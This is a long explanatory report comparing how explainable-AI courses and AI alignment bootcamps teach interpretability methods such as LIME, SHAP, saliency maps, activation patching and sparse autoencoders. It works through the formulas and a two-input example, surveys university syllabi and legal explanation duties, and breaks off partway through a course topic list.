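# Whether AI safety courses should teach classical post-hoc explainability first

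## The two families of methods and the possible teaching orders

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine learning model gives the outputs it does. Developers design a training process and supply data, and the process sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour (billions of them in a large language model). Nobody writes down the rule the model learns, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out afterwards.

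Universities and training programmes teach interpretability in two versions, and students of one may learn almost none of the methods taught in the other. A student of explainable AI learns LIME and SHAP, which score how much each feature of an input contributed to one output, and saliency maps, which display such scores as a picture. A student of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, learns to study a network's internal computation with activation patching, probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders. The question is which methods a future AI safety researcher should learn first, and whether they need the explainable-AI methods at all.

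The split is partly a historical accident. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who started the interpretability team at OpenAI and first used the phrase publicly in 2020. Most prominent machine learning research then concerned images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of internal components from saliency maps. He had heard a senior colleague at Google Brain, disillusioned with those maps, dismiss all of interpretability as bullshit. In 2021 this line of work moved from images to language models, where a separate academic community had been analysing the insides of networks for about five years. Many of the newcomers were drawn in by arguments about existential risk, published their work on blogs and forums, and knew little of the earlier research. The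 language model readings in popular beginners' guides still often start with work from 2021 or 2022.

It is hard, then, to see the alignment syllabus as a considered judgment about teaching. The two families of methods developed side by side. Language researchers were already training probes in 2015 and 2016, while LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. These dates fit poorly with the history in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), which presents the field as a sequence: LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, then probes, then pictures of attention patterns, and finally circuits and sparse autoencoders as the response to what the earlier methods lacked. If that were the whole history, a teacher could simply follow it, and the syllabus would look more like a considered judgment.

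Purpose is a better way to tell the two families apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) associates LIME, SHAP and related methods with the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and mechanistic work with the question of how a model solves a general class of problems. A bank explaining why it refused a loan faces the first question, while someone who wants to know whether a language model will behave well on inputs nobody has tried faces the second.

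### Computing attribution scores

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training without changing it. They are also input attribution methods, which score how much each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or a table column) contributed to one output. Courses in explainable AI centre on them, and this report calls them "classical methods".

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals.

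1. Rewrite the input as a row of on/off switches. For a text there is one switch per word, and for an image one per patch of similar neighbouring pixels. With every switch on, the row stands for the original input.
2. Make some thousands of variants by switching off random selections, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model f on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant z a weight for its closeness to the original x. The usual weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is a width that the user chooses.
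5. Fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, making the weighted squared error Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible. Here z′ is the row of switches for z. Allow at most K coefficients other than zero, so that a person can take in the result.
6. Read the coefficients of g as the importance scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The scores revealed that the classifier was relying on a shortcut, which its high accuracy had concealed. Ribeiro and colleagues also described the method's limits. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph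 "retro", greying out patches of the image cannot reveal the reason, and if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear approximation.

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players earn a sum together, and someone has to divide it fairly. The economist Lloyd Shapley's rule gives each player the average of what that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the sum:

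φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the score of feature i and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The exclamation mark is the factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all n! arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the formula is an average over orders.

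The scores depend on how v(S) is defined, because most models cannot accept an input with missing values. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the known values. They approximate this by filling in the missing values from the data as if features were independent of one another or, more crudely, with each feature's average. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so software estimates the scores from a sample of sets.

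Shapley values are attractive because of a theorem. Among all methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its default settings breaks at least one of these conditions. But Lundberg and Lee show that the same regression returns Shapley values if the weights in step 4 are chosen differently and the penalty on the number of coefficients is removed. On this view, the two methods are closely related and differ mainly in how they weight the variants.

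Saliency maps come from calculus. The gradient of an output with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each pixel by the size of this rate. If F(I) is the network's score for a class, such as "dog", on an image I, the map for a particular image I₀ is

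Mᵢⱼ = | ∂F / ∂Iᵢⱼ | at I = I₀

where i and j are the row and column of the pixel. For a colour image they take the largest of the three colour channels' values. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, which makes the method very cheap. The map shows which pixels one would need to change least in order to move the score most. That is some way from showing how much of the score each pixel accounts for.

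Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example of the gap. Take f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map gives x no importance, although x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for absent information, to the real input x:

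IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input), and the integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is correct. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The user must choose the baseline, commonly a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros.

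Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their method satisfies certain natural conditions. Other mathematicians found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) have since given four corrected versions of the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

### A worked example with two inputs

A two-input model is enough to show how far these methods can disagree, even when each is computed as defined. Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so that "removing" an input means setting it to 0.

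The first example is f = x₁ · x₂. With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, this is the logical AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. At (1, 1), removing either input lowers the output by 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is also 1 there. The Shapley value averages what x₁ adds over the two orders in which the inputs can arrive. If x₁ comes first, it adds f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, and if it comes second, it adds f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1, so the average is 0.5. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ at each point is α, so the average is 0.5. By symmetry, x₂ has the same scores.

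Now take f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁ · x₂. For inputs of 0 or 1, this is logical OR, so the output is 1 if either input is 1. At (1, 1), removing one input doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is also 0 there. But x₁ raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The average of the gradient 1 − α along the path is also 0.5.

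LIME falls in between, at a point that depends on the width σ. Suppose it samples all four on/off combinations equally often and fits a line with a constant term. If a variant with one input removed has weight a, then with ordinary straight-line distance the variant with both removed has weight a². Each input's coefficient is then 1/(1 + a) for the AND model and a/(1 + a) for the OR model. When σ is very large, a is near 1 and both coefficients are near 0.5. When σ is very small, a is near 0, and the coefficients approach 1 for AND and 0 for OR.

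| Score of x₁ at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | x₁ · x₂ (AND) | x₁ + x₂ − x₁ · x₂ (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when x₁ alone is absent | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in output when x₁ alone is present | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, very wide setting | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| LIME, very narrow setting | about 1 | about 0 |

All of these numbers are correct, but the methods measure different things. Removing an input tests whether the output would survive without it. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change at the current point. Shapley values and integrated gradients split the total change in output from the baseline among the inputs, and an even split is reasonable for that purpose in both models. Problems start when a reader mistakes one measurement for another. An auditor who sees 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell whether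 blocking one input would stop the behaviour, as it would in the AND model but not in the OR model.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. They call preferring one method over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right, since the model itself doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect.

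### Methods for the inside of a network

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour in terms of these internal representations and the computation that links them. Alignment courses repeatedly use four terms from this field.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run of the same model to measure the activation's causal effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one layer's activations overwritten by the saved ones and checks how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris. The researcher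 repeats this for each layer.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, though the network may not use it.

A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out a particular task. A well-known example contains induction heads, components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) describes how to find a circuit by starting at the output, using patching to test which incoming connections matter, and working backwards through those that do.

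A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers use it because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, whereas a rarely active feature may correspond to something a person can name. Researchers name the features in a separate step, and the names can be wrong.

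These tools differ from one another as much as the classical ones do. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three of them by the question each is used to answer. Probes test whether a network encodes a property, patching tests whether a component causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis is used to find the algorithm that connects input to behaviour.

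The two-input example carries over to patching almost unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. In "noising", the researcher puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. In "denoising", the researcher puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose two components A and B feed a third through an AND gate. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising either one alone does nothing. With an OR gate, noising either one alone does nothing, and denoising either one restores the behaviour. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, pair the two directions with the two gates in the same way. The two directions are the first two rows of the table above, with components in place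 of inputs, and the Shapley value for two inputs is the average of those rows. A student who has worked through the example has therefore met one of the main pitfalls of patching. This is some argument for teaching the example, but a weak one for teaching it through SHAP, since a lecturer could use components from the start.

LIME and patching are both experiments on the model. LIME changes the input and records what the model does next, while patching intervenes inside the network. This overlap counts against the common distinction between "correlational" post-hoc methods and "causal" mechanistic ones, which Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) draw in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, a position paper from the laboratory of an explainability vendor. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, regard attribution as necessary for causal explanations of what activates a component, though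 they warn that its results are often difficult to interpret. They criticize some mechanistic tools as merely correlational, including probes, which alignment courses teach.

### Four teaching orders

A teacher with a fixed number of weeks could arrange this material in at least four ways.

The conventional order puts classical methods first. In *Explainability in Machine Learning*, Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues (2022) describe a course of this type at the University of Edinburgh, with ten lectures and coding exercises on six popular techniques. The course is meant for data scientists who need to persuade a stakeholder to approve a trained model of almost any kind, and the order is easy to justify for them. Recommending it for future safety researchers also assumes that perturbing inputs, choosing baselines and checking explanations for faithfulness (how closely an explanation matches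 what the model computes) are easier to learn in a simple setting, that these skills carry over to work on model internals, and that students will not come away trusting the scores these methods produce too much.

Many alignment programmes teach only mechanistic methods. They are designed for learners who have already decided to study language models from the inside, have perhaps a few weeks or months, and can handle linear algebra and code. The goal is research on how a model solves a class of problems, and teaching LIME would take time away from that. On this view, learners will encounter whatever is valuable in the classical methods anyway. For instance, the corrupted prompt in a patching experiment serves as a baseline, and a careless choice misleads in a similar way. A difficulty for this view is that gradient-based attribution has returned as a tool inside mechanistic research, as Saphra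 and Wiegreffe point out. Its defenders can reply that a researcher who knows calculus will learn the formula in an afternoon when it is needed.

A compromise is to teach mechanistic methods first and add a short attribution unit later. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a unit from a course at Northeastern University, introduces saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP to students who have already covered circuits and probes. It uses attribution only as a first step, to find the input words that matter. Students then see which components attend to those words and use patching to test whether the components really compute the concept under study. Half of the unit concerns scepticism and validation. The unit suits apprentice researchers with a project, who need several tools and some sense of when each applies. The order rests on the assumption that someone who can already intervene inside a network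 will treat an attribution score as a hypothesis to test. That is plausible, but students may instead pay little attention to a unit on methods that their main tools appear to have replaced.

The proposal that requires the least teaching is to cover only the experiments that exposed attribution's failures. Students would learn, for example, the randomization test, which replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes, but they would not learn to run LIME or SHAP on a dataset. The goal is to teach them to judge explanations in general, including those that mechanistic methods produce. This assumes that students can absorb a warning about a method without first having relied on it and been misled. The background they need depends on the experiment. The randomization test on saliency maps requires one formula and the idea of a gradient. An attack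 that deceives LIME or SHAP makes sense only to students who know that both methods query the model on artificial variants of the input, so a course that covers such an attack would still have to teach the first three steps of the LIME procedure.

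## What explainable-AI courses teach, and why they start with LIME and SHAP

Most of the evidence about how universities order this material comes from syllabi, which list a course's topics, their sequence, and roughly how much time each one gets. Syllabi don't show what students learn, and they may not even show what the lecturer taught, since the entry "SHAP" could stand for an hour of warnings or for a software demonstration. Of the courses discussed here, only the Edinburgh course comes with any data on students' work.

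In their syllabi, most of these courses begin with models that people can read directly, such as linear regressions and small decision trees, and few start with LIME and SHAP. They then introduce LIME and SHAP among the first methods for models that people cannot read. This step is easy for students because LIME's output is itself a small linear model, and they have just learned to read regression coefficients.

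### The Edinburgh course

Bueff and colleagues give reasons for their choices, which syllabi rarely do. Their online course, taught at introductory master's level, had ten lectures, four tutorials, two assignments and a final project. Students watched recorded lectures in advance and used the live sessions for discussion. The opening lectures distinguished transparent models from opaque ones and classified the kinds of explanation. The course then covered six techniques, three of which Bueff and colleagues consider essential: SHAP, counterfactual explanations and a method called inTrees.

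A story about Jane, a data scientist who builds models for approving loans, shows what each technique is for. Jane finds transparent models too inaccurate, so she trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and computes SHAP scores for its features. The bank's managers then ask at what salary a rejection would become an approval. SHAP scores don't show this, so Jane plots how the model's output changes as an applicant's salary varies and everything else stays fixed. Next, the managers ask about a rejected applicant whom the bank's experts would have accepted. Jane looks for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision, and finds that a single missed payment made the difference.

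The managers want to know how the model treats similar applicants. Jane uses Anchors, which searches for an if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, and gets a rule such as "if the salary is above £20,000 and there are no missed payments, the loan is approved". She uses deletion diagnostics to estimate how the model would change without certain suspect training examples. Finally, she uses inTrees to condense the whole forest into a compact set of rules, and the managers feel confident that they understand the model.

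Bueff and colleagues conclude that one technique is seldom enough. The lesson is sound, but in this story Jane always moves on to a new method because somebody has asked a new question, never because an explanation has turned out to be false. The course does raise that possibility elsewhere, in the discussion of SHAP and in a last lecture on the limits of the field, where students hear that approximations can mislead.

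LIME is missing from the six. Bueff and colleagues count it as similar to Anchors and say that an instructor could teach either. SHAP gets no such substitute, and they give several reasons for including it:

- It is arguably the most popular technique in the field, so students should know it.
- It shows how an established mathematical idea can solve a new problem.
- The conditions that Shapley values satisfy lead to a discussion of which guarantees an explanation ought to offer.
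- Researchers have built biased models whose bias SHAP fails to reveal, which introduces the pitfalls of explanation methods.
- The software draws many kinds of plot, which students can inspect.
- There are several ways to define the model's output when some features are unknown, and they give different scores. Students learn that they cannot use SHAP itself as a black box.

Popularity and good software matter mainly to people who will use SHAP at work. The other reasons could also apply to a future safety researcher, but they show only that SHAP is a good teaching example. Bueff and colleagues do not compare it with an example from inside a network, such as the choice of corrupted prompt in activation patching, which would illustrate the point about definitions just as well. They also say that an instructor with a different narrative might choose more techniques for deep learning.

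Bueff and colleagues also argue that students who learn SHAP as an instance of a wider category will be able to follow later work. They expect that another technique will probably overtake SHAP in a few years, but that the goals and challenges of scoring features will hardly change. The final project partly tests this claim, because students must include at least two techniques that the course did not cover, but the published account predates the project results.

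They did have a questionnaire and one set of assignments. Sixteen students answered the questionnaire. Eight were postgraduate research students, five had non-academic jobs and three chose "other". Fourteen had not been familiar with explainable AI beforehand. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students gave an average of 4.56 for how much the course had helped their understanding, and 4.19 for how well they had grasped the differences, advantages and disadvantages of the techniques. Their confidence in applying the techniques to their own models averaged only 3.5. Answers to twelve further items, mostly from a standard questionnaire on teaching quality, were each scored from −100 to 100 and totalled 12,050 points. If everyone answered every item, that is about 63 points per answer, slightly better than "agree".

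The students evidently liked the course, but their ratings are no evidence about teaching order, because they weren't tested before the course and no second group learned the material in a different order.

Bueff and colleagues reviewed assignments by 19 students who had trained a model to predict school grades in Portuguese, computed SHAP scores, checked whether a pupil's sex influenced the results, and written an explanation for a lay reader. All 19 passed, answering at least six of eight questions correctly. They could run the code but did worse at comparing the importance of features and interpreting the plots. The sample was small, and Bueff and colleagues admit that they did not analyse the work systematically. Still, a safety researcher would take a SHAP unit mainly to learn what a score does and does not mean, and students found this hardest.

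In the final project, which takes at least 14 hours, students choose a dataset and an opaque model, and use explanations to persuade a stakeholder to accept or reject the model. This purpose suits industry better than research. Bueff and colleagues mention no requirement to check whether the explanations are faithful.

### When students hear about the failures

Harvard's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a graduate course taught by Hima Lakkaraju, Jiaqi Ma and Suraj Srinivas, moves from the methods to criticism of them much sooner. The first three weeks cover the concept of interpretability, the people who use explanations, and models interpretable by design. Week 4 introduces LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image. In week 5, students read about the pitfalls, including the randomization test for saliency maps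 and attacks that deceive LIME and SHAP.

The next five weeks cover counterfactuals, concepts, the influence of training data, theory, and links to fairness and privacy. Week 11 covers mechanistic interpretability, with two pieces by Chris Olah and a paper on Tracr, which turns a program into the weights of a network so that researchers can test their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know. Week 12 covers large language models, and week 13 covers other large models. The course spends two of its thirteen weeks on attribution and its pitfalls and one on mechanistic interpretability.

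Students on this course read why attribution scores can fail about a week after they first learn about them. This is probably less likely to leave bad habits than a term of practice with a warning at the end, although nobody has measured the difference. The schedule is also old enough that the course description gives GPT-3 as its example of a large language model, so it is weak evidence of what the same teachers would choose today.

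More recent syllabi keep the basic sequence. Two master's courses titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, at Umeå University in Sweden (2025) and Paderborn University in Germany (2026), move from interpretable models to methods for opaque ones. A course at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona covers LIME and SHAP after an introduction and a unit on law, ethics and interpretable models. At the University of Tartu in Estonia, *Masinõppe erikursus* ("special course in machine learning", 2026) consists of fifteen seminars in which students present and debate research papers. Duke University's online course *Explainable Machine Learning (XAI)* takes about ten hours and covers LIME and SHAP in the first of its three modules.

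| Course | Classical methods | Failures of the methods | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umeå University | LIME, SHAP and a related method, CIU | No specific failures; students assess the validity and reliability of explanations | None in the syllabus |
| Paderborn University | LIME, SHAP, saliency maps | None in the course description, beyond general evaluation | None in the course description |
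| Universitat Pompeu Fabra | Saliency maps, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP | Limits of integrated gradients, instability, attacks on explanations | Transformers (the networks behind language models) and text |
| University of Tartu | Feature attribution and local methods, with no names given | Seminar 9, on robustness, stability and faithfulness | Seminar 11, on deep learning and foundation models |
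| Duke University | LIME, SHAP, saliency maps | Critique of attention and saliency methods | Last of three modules |

Some explainable-AI courses teach these methods critically. The description of the course at Universitat Pompeu Fabra opens with the point that LIME and SHAP often struggle to give faithful and stable explanations. Università della Svizzera italiana, in Switzerland, warns prospective students of its *Machine Learning Explainability* course that the output of such methods can mislead when viewed out of context. Students at the University of Tartu must apply at least two methods to the same model and compare the results, an exercise likely to produce disagreements that need explaining. The blanks in the table are weaker evidence than the entries. Paderborn's description, for example, is a page of bullet points, and its lecturer may well discuss failures in class.

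The late arrival of language models is a firmer pattern. Courses that list them by name cover them in the last quarter or third, and Umeå and Paderborn do not list them at all. A student who hopes to work on the safety of language models could first spend most of a term on examples about loan applications and photographs. Some universities make up for this elsewhere. Duke's companion course, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, for instance, introduces features and circuits. There is no sign that universities are abandoning the older methods. The University of Mannheim's *Understanding Explainable AI Methods* (2026) is a seminar devoted to what its organisers call "classical attribution methods".

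### Data scientists and the duty to explain a decision

The courses' intended audiences explain this choice of material. Paderborn University asks prospective students to imagine someone whose loan application is rejected without explanation, a developer who cannot debug an AI system, and a manager who has to comply with strict regulations. NatWest, a British bank, helped fund the work at Edinburgh and advised on industrial uses. Bueff and colleagues also taught the course to data scientists in banking.

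These people mostly work with tables in which each column has a meaning, such as salary or number of missed payments, so a score for each column is at least an answer that a customer or manager can read. They may have to explain a random forest this year and a neural network the next, and LIME and the general version of SHAP work on both.

Some of them also have a legal duty to explain. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86* (2026), this right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These systems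 include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

The act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The amendment did not change Article 86, so on paper the right has applied since August 2026, but it depends on a category whose definition takes effect sixteen months later. It is unclear whether a rejected applicant could enforce the right before then. The act will generally cover systems already on the market by December 2027 only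 if their design changes significantly after that date.

Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already grants the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the EU's data protection law contains an equivalent right.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected loan applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, shapes how lenders communicate these "adverse actions", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to the law firm Steptoe, the three main changes remove liability for policies that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate,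 narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict credit programmes for particular groups. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons, so lenders still need explanations for individual applicants, but they have lost one legal incentive to search their models for unintended bias.

None of this requires anyone to use SHAP. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) notes in a guide for businesses that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions on how to comply. A ranking of feature scores looks like a list of reasons, which partly explains why it appeals to lenders. But BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, an applicant needs to know what would have changed the outcome. Shapley values do not provide this information, as we saw when the AND and OR models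 received identical scores. Jane ran into the same limit and used a counterfactual instead.

The legal argument for starting with classical methods therefore supports teaching data scientists a range of methods for explaining individual decisions. It gives future safety researchers little reason to start there, because their work doesn't involve explaining decisions to rejected applicants.

### Rudin's objection

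Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks even the data scientists are learning the wrong thing. She made the case in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

A post-hoc explanation is a simpler account that approximates the model. If it agreed with the model on every input, the organisation could use it to make decisions and discard the model. Since it doesn't agree everywhere, it is wrong about some cases, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is among them. Rudin also disputes the usual defence of opaque models, that organisations must accept imperfect explanations to get accurate predictions. With tabular data and meaningful columns, a carefully built interpretable model often predicts about as well as an opaque one. Rudin concludes that organisations should use a model people can read when a decision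 can seriously harm someone.

Bueff and colleagues acknowledge that there are good arguments for this position, but reply that most businesses will probably be comfortable with conventional machine learning models, and that explanations will then help to check, debug and improve them. This is a reasonable forecast of what employers will do, and a course for working data scientists has to take employers as they are, but it doesn't answer the objection. The course materials also tend to assume the trade-off between accuracy and transparency that Rudin disputes. Jane gives up on transparent models because they are not accurate enough, and one discussion question offers students a choice between a medical system with 98% accuracy and a transparent model with 88%. Another question, however, asks for cases in which transparent models do better.

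Other courses respond by teaching interpretable models as well. Harvard's course spends a week on them before introducing attribution, and lists Rudin's paper as additional reading in the week on pitfalls. Courses at Paderborn, Tartu and Pompeu Fabra also teach them before LIME and SHAP. Students on these courses at least know that there is an alternative to explaining an opaque model, which someone who learned only the SHAP software might not know.

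Rudin's argument seems stronger to me for loan decisions, because the data are tabular and the lender chooses the model.

 

Post-hoc methods remain useful when the person examining a model cannot replace it. An outside auditor of a bank's model, for example, may still be able to query it, and LIME and SHAP need only query access.

Safety researchers are in a position closer to the auditor's. They can't use Rudin's remedy, because nobody can replace a large language model with a short list of rules that does the same work. The first half of the argument still applies, including to mechanistic explanations. A circuit that accounts for most of a network's behaviour on a task is also a simpler approximation, and it will be wrong about some inputs.

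## What alignment courses and fellowships teach instead

People who want to work on AI safety often train outside degree programmes, in bootcamps, online courses, student groups and fellowships that last from a few days to a few months. Most of these focus on large language models, and their published syllabi rarely mention LIME, SHAP or saliency maps. Recent university courses on AI safety at Harvard and Berkeley also leave these methods out.

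### ARENA's five days on interpretability

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week bootcamp in London. It scheduled its ninth run for October and November 2026, with room for about 30 people. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks cover transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), with one week for each. Participants spend the final week on a research project. Interpretability gets fewer than five working days, because participants spend part of its week learning what a transformer is.

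ARENA requires applicants to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and it sends them about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. The exercises are free online, and *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) describes working through them alone. Kaieda rarely got stuck on the mathematics but found it hard to keep track of the shapes of tensors, the many-dimensional arrays of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. Practice with SHAP on a table of loan applicants would do little to prepare students to work with tensors.

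The interpretability chapter has twelve sets of exercises, which Kaieda lists in this order:

1. Learners build a transformer from scratch.
2. In an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, they look for induction heads and analyse how a small model's components work together.
3. Four sets deal with what activations represent. They cover probes, steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding something to its activations), sparse autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.
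4. Two sets deal with circuits. In one, learners reproduce the circuit with which a small language model completes "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other covers attribution graphs, which map how internal features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.
5. Four sets use small models, most of them trained for a narrow task such as matching brackets, modular arithmetic or the board game Othello. The last one covers superposition, the way a network packs in more features than it has dimensions.

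Nobody finishes the whole chapter in a week, so participants do the core exercises and then choose from the rest. The newer sets contain one or two days of material each, and at that rate the chapter would take 12 to 24 days. A note in ARENA's code repository describes everything after the first two sets as optional, although Kaieda suspects that the note is out of date. According to ARENA, members of the January and February 2026 cohort estimated that they would have needed 3.2 weeks to learn the week's content on their own. Space is limited even for mechanistic topics. The list for the eighth run, in May and June, included sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but the shorter list for the ninth includes neither, though it does include probes and steering.

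LIME, SHAP and saliency maps do not appear in the topic lists for the three 2026 runs or in the titles of the twelve sets, though an exercise may still mention them in passing. Some of the ideas behind them are taught. To build an attribution graph, learners write code that runs backward passes through the model to compute the gradient of one internal feature with respect to another. Saliency maps use the same calculation, but with respect to input pixels. In a later chapter, on models that write out their reasoning, learners regenerate one part of the reasoning and check how the rest changes, much as LIME alters an input and records the new output. A learner could pick up both techniques without hearing that earlier researchers had used them and found problems with them.

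ARENA does teach scepticism through its own material. In one exercise, learners work out why a steering experiment failed. Kaieda, who ran further experiments beyond the exercises, plans to write about two tools that gave opposite results on whether the same component was important. This is close to what the AND and OR models showed about attribution scores, and Kaieda found it inside a language model. However, one enthusiastic learner is weak evidence about the other participants, and this finding came from experiments outside the curriculum.

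The available results are self-assessments. ARENA asked the 26 participants in its eighth run to rate their skills before and after the programme, and their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The survey did not measure whether they could tell when a circuit is wrong, which a person can be unable to do even if they are confident of finding one. Results on that ability would be more useful here, because the best reason for teaching the classical methods is that their failures might train it.

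The way ARENA writes its exercises may explain some of its choices. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes exercise sets based on particular research papers. The superposition set mostly explores a paper by the AI company Anthropic, and another set follows work by David Bau and colleagues while also introducing a software library. A curriculum built by replicating notable recent papers will contain few methods from 2016 and 2017, even if nobody decides to exclude them.

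### A single session in a general safety course

Broader courses have much less time. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course of 30 hours, which participants take either over six weeks or in six days. For each unit they read and write for two to three hours and then join a two-hour video discussion with about eight others and an expert facilitator. The main topics are:

- alignment, including training on human feedback
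- mechanistic interpretability
- evaluations and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses
- AI control, or ways to use a model safely even if it tries to cause harm
- scalable oversight, or supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check

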